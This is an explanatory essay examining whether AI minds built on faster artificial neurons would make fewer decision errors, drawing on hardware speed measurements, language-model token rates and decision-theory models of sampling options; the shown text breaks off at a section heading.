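# Whether Minds Built from Faster Artificial Neurons Would Make Fewer Decision Errors

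## The claim and the three steps it depends on

An artificial neuron is a small unit of computation that adds up incoming signals and passes the result to other units, loosely as a nerve cell does. A few research groups build these units directly in circuitry, but in most AI systems they exist only as arithmetic that a chip performs. Either way, the transistors can switch millions of times faster than a nerve cell can fire. Several writers on AI have concluded that a mind running on such hardware could think far faster than a person. One might also expect it to make fewer mistakes, because it could picture hundreds of ways things might go in the time a person pictures one or two, and pick the best.

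Different writers defend different parts of this argument. In *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron "can operate a million times faster than its biological counterpart", though he thought that better architecture and learning algorithms might matter even more. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, gives a ratio of ten million by comparing neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 billion cycles a second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage, in which Bostrom also infers that whatever a brain does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred successive operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. Brains make up for this by doing a vast number of things at once.

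A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's terms, is a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost to stop. For the 10,000-fold mind, a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

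The arithmetic is mostly right. Eight hours at a million times human speed is about 900 years of thinking. The teacup example overstates the time a bit, since a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times speed. But these examples assume the speed-up without showing how to get it from fast components.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to derive a machine's speed advantage from its components. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. They calculate that even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, it would still be 10,000 times faster than a human. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a looser version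 of the argument in *llms can be faster* (2025), saying that no law of nature requires an AI of human ability to think at human speed, so an AI hardly smarter than people could still be much faster.

Fewer sources link speed to decisions. Sotala (2012) comes closest in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He writes that a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might have twice as many thoughts in the same time, and that the advantage would be most apparent in decisions under time pressure. Even a mind that ran only 10% faster would gain more than a month over a year, and Sotala expects it to outcompete any slower mind with equal skills and resources.

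### The argument at full strength

At first glance, running faster can only help a mind make decisions. Suppose two minds have the same knowledge, skills and goals, but one runs a thousand times faster. The slower mind needs half a second to imagine how one action would turn out, so if it has half a second to decide, it imagines one outcome and acts. The faster mind needs half a millisecond per outcome, so it can imagine a thousand in the same time and choose the action with the best one. If the other 999 actions turn out to be worthless, it can still do what the slower mind would have done.

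The half second is a round number chosen for the example. Brains may well be faster, at least for simple things. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (2020), Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues recorded from a brain region involved in memory and navigation while rats ran through a maze. As a rat approached a fork, its neurons alternated between patterns for the left and right paths, switching about every 125 milliseconds. Quanta Magazine's *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* adds that the cells for the two turns never fired together.

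Studies of people give similar figures. Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans*, measured the magnetic fields of people's brains during a task of choosing paths through six pictured objects. When no object was on the screen, the brain ran through about four of them in roughly 120 milliseconds, moving backwards along permitted paths. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found forward sequences in the seconds before a choice, with about 70 milliseconds between pictures. These sequences were stronger on trials where planning ahead was more useful.

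At an eighth of a second per outcome, the thousandfold mind would consider 4,000 outcomes in its half second. An eighth of a second may be too short, though. These experiments detected brief neural patterns that stand for a place or a picture, and working out how an employer would react to a resignation letter surely takes longer.

The argument has three steps, and each can fail without the others:

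1. Fast components give fast thought.
2. Fast thought gives more simulated options.
3. More simulated options give fewer decision errors.

A simulated option is a possible action whose outcome a mind works out, in imagination or by computation, before acting. A decision error is any choice that turns out worse than another that was available, so even a careful person can commit one through bad luck. The gain from faster components can shrink at every step, so making them ten million times faster may improve decisions by a far smaller factor.

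### Three meanings of "fast"

Much of the disagreement about the step from components to thought comes from using the word "speed" for three quantities. Serial speed is how many steps a system completes per second when each step depends on the one before. Latency is the time from a question or event to the system's answer. Throughput is the total work a system does per second, including work done in parallel.

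A launderette with fifty machines and a forty-minute wash has a throughput of 75 loads an hour and a latency of forty minutes. Adding another fifty machines would not reduce the latency. Greater serial speed would, meaning machines that soaked, washed and rinsed faster, because each stage has to wait for the one before.

Language models show the same split. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), points out that a chip can work on many users' requests during the time it takes to produce one token, so its throughput can be enormous without any user's reply arriving sooner. Someone who describes an AI as thinking thousands of times faster than a person could mean any of the three, but the teacup story requires serial speed.

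### What each step needs

For fast components to give fast thought, a thought must not take too many component operations in a row. The relation is a simple division:

speed-up of thought = (component speed ÷ neuron speed) ÷ (component operations in series per neural step)

With Yudkowsky and Soares's numbers, the advantage is 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or 10,000. If the second figure were ten million, there would be no advantage. They regard a thousand as very generous to the brain. It amounts to reading the strength of a spike a thousand times, with each reading affecting the next in ways that no fixed circuit could shortcut. The figure covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They report no scientific consensus on that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in series, because biological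 computation tends to be parallel.

Erdil objects to this kind of comparison. He argues that one tick of a chip's clock does not correspond to any useful piece of thinking, because fetching data and multiplying large tables of numbers each take many ticks, and a language model chains many such multiplications together. He concluded in 2024 that the AI models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were far better at parallel work.

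These positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that they mean to show what is physically possible with existing transistors, while Erdil describes how graphics chips ran neural networks when he wrote. A design can be possible even if nobody has built it or would find it worth the money. But Erdil shows that the ratio of clock speed to firing rate is not enough, by itself, to determine how fast a given AI thinks.

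The human brain gives us reason not to infer the speed of thought from the speed of individual neurons. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* describes a survey of past studies in which the researchers Zheng and Meister estimated that people think at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Individual neurons are capable of much higher rates, and Zheng calls the gap a paradox.

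Faster thought leads to more simulated options only under certain conditions, one of which is that time was short to begin with. Someone with a week to choose between two jobs has about 800,000 waking half-seconds to imagine how each would go. If she chooses badly, a shortage of time for imagining is probably not the reason. This is presumably why Sotala singles out time-critical decisions.

The mind also has to come up with new options. Kay's rats had two paths ahead of them. If the same process ran a thousand times faster, it would switch between left and right 8,000 times a second, but there would still be only two options. Speed increases the number of simulations, but whether it increases the number of different options depends on how the mind generates them and whether the situation offers more than a handful.

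Parallel processing, like serial speed, can let a mind consider more options. Separate options can often be evaluated side by side, so a system with many slow parts could also consider hundreds at once. Sotala notes that parallel hardware might not make a mind quicker but could let it follow more trains of thought and take more into account. The steps that have to happen in order limit the gain. Under Amdahl's law, which he cites, *n* processors speed up a job by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the job that can run in parallel. With *f* at 0.9, a thousand processors give a speed-up of slightly less than ten.

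*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. For simulated options, this roughly means that parallel hardware lets a mind examine more options, while serial speed lets it follow each one further ahead. A thousand processors can each examine a different opening move, but each must still work out a reply before it can work out the reply to that reply.

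Simulating more options reduces errors only if a better action is among the extra options, the simulation ranks it above the rest, and the mind acts on that ranking. Even the third step can't be taken for granted. According to the review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, rats' brains alternate between representing possible paths, but this alternation does not reliably predict which path the animal takes. The rat therefore may not be running through its options and choosing the best one.

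### Three sources of error

Whether the ranking is correct depends on why the mind would otherwise have erred, so the argument needs to distinguish between causes of error, which tend to be easy to miss when the errors are all called "mistakes".

Some errors come from too little thought. For example, a father agrees to drive a friend to the airport at four, forgetting that he picks up his daughter from school at half past three. He knew about both commitments and would have noticed the conflict if he had thought for ten more seconds.

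Other errors come from a wrong model of the world. A home baker who is running late doubles the oven temperature because she believes this will halve the baking time. The cake burns on the outside and stays raw in the middle. If she had first imagined a thousand versions of the plan, with different tins on different shelves, she would have applied the same false rule to every one, and might only have become more confident in it.

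Other errors come from missing information. For example, a driver picks one of two roads home without knowing that a tree fell across it ten minutes earlier. Checking a traffic report would have helped him, but thinking for longer would not, because nothing he knew favoured the other road.

A rough test for telling these apart is to give the same person more time with the same beliefs and evidence. If the choice gets better, the original error came from too little thought. Since a faster mind is in effect a mind with more time, speed acts directly only on errors of this kind. It can reduce the others indirectly. With longer to think, the baker might recall that meat chars on a high flame while the inside stays cold, and start to doubt her rule. The driver might think of checking the traffic. But then the baker already had the evidence she needed and had not thought it through, and it is the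 traffic report that prevents the driver's error.

Sotala similarly distinguishes biases that come from limited computation from biases that come from false assumptions, but one of his examples shows that the two can be hard to separate. When people are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Deliberate thought can correct this by bringing in reasons why growth might stall. More time could therefore help, but only if a mind spends it looking for such reasons and knows enough to find some. A mind that ran a million times faster but kept the shortcut would give the same answer sooner. Sotala suggests that a digital mind fix this by editing the shortcut, which would change how it thinks and has little to do with its speed.

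Overconfidence and hindsight bias are less common among people who score higher on general intelligence, and he takes this as a sign that computational limits cause at least some flaws in human reasoning. The inference is plausible but weak, because high scorers may also know more or have better habits of checking themselves, and the correlation cannot separate these factors from processing power.

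The mix of causes limits how many bad decisions speed can directly prevent. If 40 of a person's 100 worst decisions came from too little thought (an invented figure), even unlimited speed would not prevent the other 60 until something else changed. The real share must vary widely between activities. A chess player sees the whole board and knows the rules exactly, so nearly every blunder comes from not thinking far enough ahead. Someone deciding whom to hire has only an hour's interview and a shaky theory of what makes a good colleague, so too little thought probably causes a smaller share of their mistakes.

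## From fast components to fast thought: hardware measurements

Researchers have built artificial neurons and synapses that work thousands or millions of times faster than those in a brain, but nobody has built a mind out of them. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on the next, and a brain learns largely by strengthening or weakening its synapses.

### Measurements on single devices

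In *Ultralow power artificial synapses using nanotextured magnetic Josephson junctions* (2018), Schneider, Donnelly and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a synapse made from a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) separated by a thin barrier. The junction gives off voltage spikes when the current passes a critical level. The researchers filled the barrier with tiny magnetic clusters, and lining these up lowered the critical level, so the synapse fired more easily. According to NIST, the synapse fires a billion times a second, compared with 50 times for a brain cell.

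IEEE Spectrum's report on the work gives a higher figure of 100 gigahertz or more, but this is for the voltage spikes of ordinary Josephson junctions. It is a hundred times the rate NIST gives for the synapse itself.

The NIST synapses run within a few degrees of absolute zero, and the team simulated larger systems instead of building them. Schneider told AFCEA, an association for defence electronics, that his group had shown tens of devices working individually and that practical use would probably need millions. A 2020 follow-up, *Synaptic weighting in single flux quantum neuromorphic computing*, again covers only single synapses. It gives the density of superconducting circuits as about a million junctions per square centimetre, far below that of ordinary chips.

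*Nanosecond protonic programmable resistors for analog deep learning* (Onen, Emond and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known room-temperature device, a resistor built at MIT that stores the strength of a connection as an electrical resistance. A voltage pulse of 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) changes the stored value by pushing protons into or out of the resistor. According to the paper, this is at least 10,000 times as fast as a biological synapse, while MIT's publicity says about a million times. The paper's figure is safer to quote, because in a podcast by Chen, *Resistance of analog deep learning device responds in ~5 nanoseconds*, Onen uses the million-fold figure to compare the device with earlier ones of the same kind, which took milliseconds.

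Those 5 nanoseconds are the time for one small step of learning, not for a thought. In the experiments, the researchers spent about a second reading the new value after each pulse, so one endurance test of 100,000 pulses took 30 hours, though the resistor was changing state for only half a millisecond of that. Using longer pulses was unsafe, because at the same voltage the device began to misbehave with pulses over 40 nanoseconds and failed at 90.

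Segall, Nichols and colleagues (2025) reported the fastest recent measurement in *Learning dynamics on the picosecond timescale in a superconducting synapse structure*. They connected one superconducting neuron, which pulsed up to about 13 billion times a second, to one synapse. The synapse grew stronger only if two pulses reached it within 16.1 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of each other. No instrument outside the refrigerator could record pulses that short, so the researchers measured voltages averaged over milliseconds and matched them to a circuit simulation. The close match makes the figure credible. But the synapse also loses its added strength on a timescale of 7.8 nanoseconds, or about a hundred pulses at full speed.

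Two newer papers expand what hardware neurons can do more than they improve on the speed record. *Resonate-and-Fire Photonic-Electronic Spiking Neurons* (2025) presents a neuron that responds to the timing of rapid light pulses, as some biological neurons respond to the rhythm of their inputs. *Pattern recognition with superconducting wirelet neurons* (2026) describes a superconducting strip, 20 nanometres thick, that produces spikes at a rate the experimenters tune by changing the current.

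### From a nanosecond clock to 50 tokens a second

Today's language models run on ordinary transistors, and people can measure the speed of both the whole system and its parts. A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of learned values called weights. A layer cannot start until the one below it has finished.

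In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil works out what this means for Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip that many companies used for AI:

- One clock cycle takes about a nanosecond.
- Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
- With these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second).
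- A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
- A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, so a token needs 200 in a row, and 200 × 100 microseconds is 20 milliseconds.

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times for each one.

The weakest assumption here is that the chip must run efficiently. Replacing the 100 microseconds with the 4.5-microsecond minimum gives 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens a second. No single A100 could run a large model at that speed, since the multiplications would have to be tiny. But an operator can get closer to it by splitting each multiplication among several chips and leaving much of their capacity idle. So the speed of 50 tokens a second was partly a result of companies choosing to use their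 chips efficiently.

That number was soon out of date. Willison (2024) reported in *Cerebras Inference* that in August 2024 the chip company Cerebras was already offering 1,800 tokens a second on a model with 8 billion weights and 450 on one with 70 billion.

### Generation speeds in 2026

The fastest speed on record for a language model comes from the HC1, a chip that the Canadian start-up Taalas announced in February 2026. Its transistors permanently encode the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the chip does not load them from memory. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives speeds for two more flexible kinds of specialised chip.

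Ordinary graphics chips have also reached what looked like their limit. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and its partner TileRT passed 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-weight model on one standard server. According to Dr. Web's *1000 Tokens/s*, they did it by storing many of the weights in fewer bits, predicting several tokens in each pass and removing the small pauses between steps on the chip. One of Erdil's assumptions, that each token needs its own pass through all the layers, doesn't hold when a model predicts several tokens at once.

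*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports how fast OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models, runs on Cerebras hardware.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second (up to) | Time per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | Taalas |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq LPX | 3,431 | 0.3 ms | Hart |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cerebras CS-4 | 2,500 | 0.4 ms | Hart |
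| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (1 trillion weights) | 8 standard graphics chips | 1,200 | 0.8 ms | Dr. Web |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | 750 | 1.3 ms | Er |

The HC1 writes a whole token in less time than Erdil allowed for one efficient matrix multiplication. But it runs a small model from July 2024, and Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Taalas describes the model's weights as "aggressively quantized". Each weight is rounded to 3 or 6 bits, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. More capable models in the table tend to be slower. Erdil similarly points out that removing layers from a model makes its answers faster but worse.

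Most users also don't get the record speeds. Er describes GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode as 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5. Erdil's figure of 50 has failed as a limit, but it was still a fair description of a leading model in ordinary service in the summer of 2026. Speed also depends on how many users share a chip. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that by October OpenAI was selling a mode of its newer GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's graphics chips and generates tokens up to 8 times faster than the standard mode.

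Erdil estimates that a fast typist writes about one word a second and that 50 tokens make perhaps 20 words. By these estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 300 times as fast as the typist, and the HC1 nearly 7,000 times as fast. These ratios compare only writing speeds, and a model may write hundreds of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance.

The argument about simulated options depends on how many options a model can simulate in a split second. Suppose that describing an action and following its consequences takes 100 tokens, about a short paragraph. In half a second, a model running at 50 tokens a second gets through a quarter of one option, GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed gets through nearly four, and the HC1 gets through 85. A single stream of written reasoning therefore still can't cover hundreds of options in a split second, even on the fastest chip, though many streams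 running side by side could.

### Memory, distance and heat

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that the brain itself uses dedicated hardware, with a physical connection for every synapse, and that a machine could do the same. If each of the 175 billion weights in a model the size of GPT-3.5 had its own multiplying circuit, the model could run one to two million times faster than a brain. The engineer estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. He thought nobody would build it, because slower systems that share their circuits earn far more for the same silicon and power.

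Memory access is the first obstacle such a machine removes. A conventional chip keeps a model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them as it works. A model with 8 billion weights uses all of them for every token, so the chip must fetch 8 trillion weights a second to give a single user 1,000 tokens a second. AI Central's *Hardwired* says that modern AI chips spend about 90% of their energy moving data. Cerebras shortens the distance data travels by building one chip the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its processors. Taalas removes the need to fetch weights by using a single transistor to both store a weight and multiply by it. Gwern had included hard-wired weights in a 2025 list of ten routes to faster models, along with higher clock speeds, better cooling and computing with light.

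A hard-wired model can barely change. Small add-on adjustments are possible, but anything more requires manufacturing a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). (The chipmaker AMD said in August that it would buy Taalas.) Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the same problem in their simplest picture of a fast brain, where fixed circuits compute which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed but could not learn. Their 10,000-fold estimate allows for richer behaviour, but not for the time signals take to travel between the parts.

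Erdil's main objection to the engineer was the distance signals would have to travel. If a brain-like machine needed 10¹⁵ multiplying circuits, one for each connection in a high estimate of the brain's total, it would have about 2 billion times as many as an H100. An H100 covers about 1,000 square millimetres, so the machine would cover 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. If a signal had to cross the machine on every tick, the clock could run at no more than about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer had put the brain at about 1,000 steps a second, so the machine's advantage would be 300-fold, far less than a million-fold.

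The engineer answered that nobody would run the whole machine on one clock. He would spread the circuits over roughly 10,000 chips, assign a cluster of chips to each layer and join them with optical links, so that the clock on each chip could stay fast. A further reply was that the delay between chips would still add to the time per token, which seems right. The layout still helps, however. If 200 layers share 2 square kilometres equally, each occupies a square 100 metres on a side. Light crosses that distance in a third of a microsecond, which would allow about 3,000 times the brain's rate.

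More generally, a brain step of one millisecond gives light time to travel 300 kilometres. A machine that runs *k* times faster gives it time for only 300/*k* kilometres per step:

- 30 metres at 10,000 times the brain's speed
- 30 centimetres at a million times
- 3 centimetres at ten million times, the ratio in Bostrom's comparison

So the speed of light allows a mind to be sped up 10,000-fold even if its hardware fills a large hall. A mind sped up a million-fold would have to keep all the parts that depend on each other at each step within a space about the size of a microwave oven.

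Stacking the chips would shorten the distances, but it makes heat a problem. A transistor releases some energy each time it switches, so packing circuits closer together or running them faster produces more heat in each cubic centimetre. Erdil allows that a machine with a slow enough clock might run cool enough to stack. Gwern instead imagines circuits running at 100 gigahertz in a pool of coolant. They would burn up at once if the cooling failed. He guesses that a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware in 2025 might eventually take 10 milliseconds. This is informed speculation, and he doubts that anyone would need that speed.

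Superconducting devices partly avoid the problem. NIST says its synapse uses about one ten-thousandth of the energy of a human one. But cooling the devices also takes power, and at a million junctions per square centimetre, the circuits would take up far more room than silicon, which would again lengthen the distances between components.

Even with these limits, a machine could run much faster than a human brain. But the limits make the millionfold figures much less plausible than the 10,000-fold one, at least for a machine with as many connections as a brain.

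### A brain is slower than its parts

Brains show a similar gap between parts and whole. Zheng and Meister, whose estimate of 10 bits a second came up earlier, collected nearly a century of measurements, including the feats of memory champions. Most of the results fell between 5 and 20 bits a second, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. They calculated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

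Typing shows how to calculate such a figure. A fast typist enters 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. Because English is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

Zheng and Meister do not know why the rate is so low when the region behind the forehead that handles decisions has billions of neurons. They suspect that the brain's need to switch between tasks and combine information from different circuits contributes. Meister also stresses that people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Anthony Zador and Nicole Rust, two neuroscientists outside the study, praised it to Scientific American, and Zador called the limit "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

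There is good reason to doubt that the estimate measures the speed of thinking, however, because it counts the information in what people do, and a lot of thought can go into very little behaviour. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but she is hardly thinking a thousand times more slowly than the typist.

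The comparison with the senses is also lopsided, because the billion bits are raw signal and the 10 bits are what remains after the brain has discarded nearly all of it. A smoke detector samples the air all day and outputs one bit, but that doesn't show that its electronics are slow. The count also depends on what is included. A waiter carrying a full tray through a crowd adjusts dozens of muscles from moment to moment, and a count of his deliberate choices would miss the information in those corrections.

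Even if the estimate is correct, it does not count against a fast brain emulation. If every part of a brain ran 10,000 times faster, whatever limits behaviour to 10 bits a second would also run 10,000 times faster, and the rate would rise to 100,000 bits a second. This reasoning applies only to a faithful copy, because a mind with a different design would have its own bottlenecks, and its builders would have to measure the whole system to find them.

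## How many simulated options are worth running: decision theory

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, can quantify the reduction in errors from running more simulations. That reduction depends on whether the extra simulations repeat the same few options or cover new ones, and on what kind of mistakes the simulations contain.

### Two options and a majority vote

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how much people lose by deciding from only a few imagined cases. One of their examples is a driver who can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel and doesn't know which will have less traffic. She imagines one way the traffic might be and notes which route would be quicker. This imagined case is a sample, and its chance of coming to mind equals the probability she gives it. If she thinks the bridge has a 70% chance of being quicker, about 70% of her samples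 will favour it. She takes *k* samples and picks the route that is quicker in most of them.

Two probabilities determine how often she is right:

- *p* is the probability, given her beliefs, that the more promising route really is the quicker one. It lies between 0.5 and 1.
- *q* is the probability that most of her *k* samples favour the more promising route.

She can be right in two ways. Either the vote picks the more promising route and that route is quicker, or the vote picks the other one and she gets lucky:

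accuracy = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.7, she is right 58% of the time with one sample and 61% with three. With unlimited samples, *q* reaches 1 and she is right 70% of the time.

She won't usually know *p* in advance, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all its values, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. They plotted the results without giving a formula, but an exact one follows from their model when *k* is odd:

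average accuracy = 3/4 − 1/(4(*k* + 2))

When *p* is spread evenly, every split of the votes is equally likely. A route that wins *s* of *k* votes is the quicker one with probability (*s* + 1)/(*k* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Averaging this over the possible winning totals, from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*, gives the formula.

| Samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (a coin flip) | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
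| 3 | 70.0% |
| 11 | 73.1% |
| 101 | 74.8% |
| 1,001 | 74.98% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample adds almost 17 percentage points to accuracy, and all the later ones add about 8. Even unlimited sampling leaves an error rate of 25%, because the remaining errors come from missing information. A driver with unlimited samples knows exactly what her beliefs imply and always picks the more promising route, but the other route still turns out quicker a quarter of the time.

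If one mind has time for a single sample and another is a thousand times faster, the slower one errs in 33% of such choices and the faster one in 25%. Cutting errors by a quarter is worthwhile, but the faster mind gets nearly all of that benefit from its first hundred samples.

The result depends on how *p* varies across choices. When *p* is close to 0.5, the driver's accuracy stays close to chance however long she thinks. When *p* is close to 1, her first sample almost always gives the right answer. Vul and colleagues found that extra samples help most when *p* is around 0.7, so a mind that mostly faced such choices would gain more from speed than the average suggests.

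They also warn that one sample may take a lot of work, because it has to be an independent draw that properly reflects the thinker's beliefs. Producing one from a complicated picture of the world may need a long chain of calculation, and a slow mind under time pressure might not finish even one. Speed would then matter far more than it does in going from one sample to three, because a mind with no samples would have to guess.

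### Rare disasters

The model treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the driver is instead deciding whether to overtake on a blind bend, and believes there is a 1 in 50 chance of an oncoming car. If she imagines the road once, there is a 98% chance that she pictures it clear and pulls out. The chance that none of her samples includes a car is still 82% with ten samples, but about 2% with 200. In a case like this, a mind that could run hundreds of simulations in a split second would have a large advantage, provided it weighed the crash by how bad it is instead of going with the majority of its samples.

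Vul and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, using Russian roulette as their example, and suggest that a mind with few samples could imagine high-stakes situations more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea by arguing that people's tendency to overrate memorable extremes may be a sensible use of limited time. If so, a mind can partly make up for imagining few outcomes by choosing which ones to imagine. But the driver has to know to worry about oncoming cars, and a mind that sampled widely might find dangers it had not thought to look for.

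### When samples cost time

A mind that makes many decisions in a row also loses time by thinking. Vul and colleagues measure this loss by comparing the time a sample takes with the time needed to act. If acting takes two seconds and a sample takes 0.2 seconds, the ratio of action time to sample time is 10.

In their starkest case, an action takes as long as a sample (a ratio of 1) and mistakes carry no penalty. Someone with 100 seconds and one-second actions can make 100 random guesses and get about 50 right. If she takes a one-second sample before each action, she has time for only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right just to match that score, so she should guess without sampling.

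When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, at least one sample is always worth taking. Vul and colleagues found that taking exactly one sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling, though by the exact formula the best number switches from one to three at a ratio of 9. They speculate that ratios near 10 are realistic for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds.

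Faster thought raises the ratio, because samples get cheaper while actions take as long as before. In the same model, with equal gains and losses, the best number of samples grows roughly as the square root of the ratio:

| Action time ÷ sample time | Best number of samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 70.0% |
| 100 | 9 | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 74.8% |

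A mind that starts at a ratio of 10 and becomes a thousand times faster should therefore take 33 times as many samples, which raises its accuracy by less than five percentage points.

Accuracy alone understates the gain, however, because the faster mind makes more decisions per hour as well as slightly better ones. At a ratio of 10, three samples add 30% to the time each decision takes, while at 10,000, 99 samples add only 1%. If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the faster mind scores about 59% more per hour. In this model, the higher output of fast minds is therefore a better argument for them than their lower error rate.

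The basic model leaves out another advantage of speed. Vul and colleagues point out that the world may change while someone is thinking, leaving their answer out of date. This happens less often to a faster mind.

### More than two options

Vul and colleagues also looked at choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, with exactly one correct. One sample was still best over a wide range of sampling times, but as each sample took less time, the best number rose more steeply than with two options, reaching 75 in the range they tested.

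The value of thinking also changes. If every way of dividing belief among the options is equally likely, as in their simulations, standard formulas give the accuracy of one sample and of unlimited samples:

| Options | Guessing | One sample | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 52.1% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 12.7% |

With 32 options, a mind with unlimited thought is right about twice as often as one that draws a single sample. That is a much bigger relative improvement than with two options, so speed is more useful when there are more options. But even the mind with unlimited thought is wrong 87% of the time, because its limited information leaves its beliefs spread over so many options that the most likely one usually isn't correct.

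In many real choices, no single option is "correct", but some are better than others. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021) studied this case in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models*. In their model, a chooser has a fixed total time to examine options from a very large set. The longer it examines an option, the less noisy its estimate of that option's value, and it finally picks the option that seems best. If it examines only one option, it has nothing to compare it with, but if it spreads its time over too many, each estimate is almost pure noise and the choice is little better than chance.

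The best number in between depends on what they call capacity:

capacity = (variance of the options' true values ÷ variance of the noise) × total time

Here the noise is the amount that builds up in one unit of time. When capacity is far below 1, it is best to examine exactly five options, whatever the distribution of values. When capacity is large, the best number of options grows more slowly than capacity.

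If a mind thinks a thousand times faster, its effective total time rises a thousandfold, and so does its capacity. How much this helps depends on whether there are exceptional options to find. If the true values follow a bell curve, a few options are far better than the rest. In that case, by Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote's formula, a chooser with a capacity of 1 does best with about six options and gains about half a standard deviation over an average pick (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). A chooser with a capacity of 1,000 could examine 200 options and gain 2.5 standard deviations. This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim about hundreds of options. But if the values are spread evenly between a worst and a best, a thousandfold increase in capacity raises the best number of options only about tenfold, and the gain can't exceed 1.7 standard deviations.

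Both results concern single choices. For plans with many steps, *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) reports that a mind with limited capacity should almost always consider just a couple of actions at each step and follow them as far ahead as possible. A fast mind would then use much of its extra speed to look further ahead.

### Deciding when to stop

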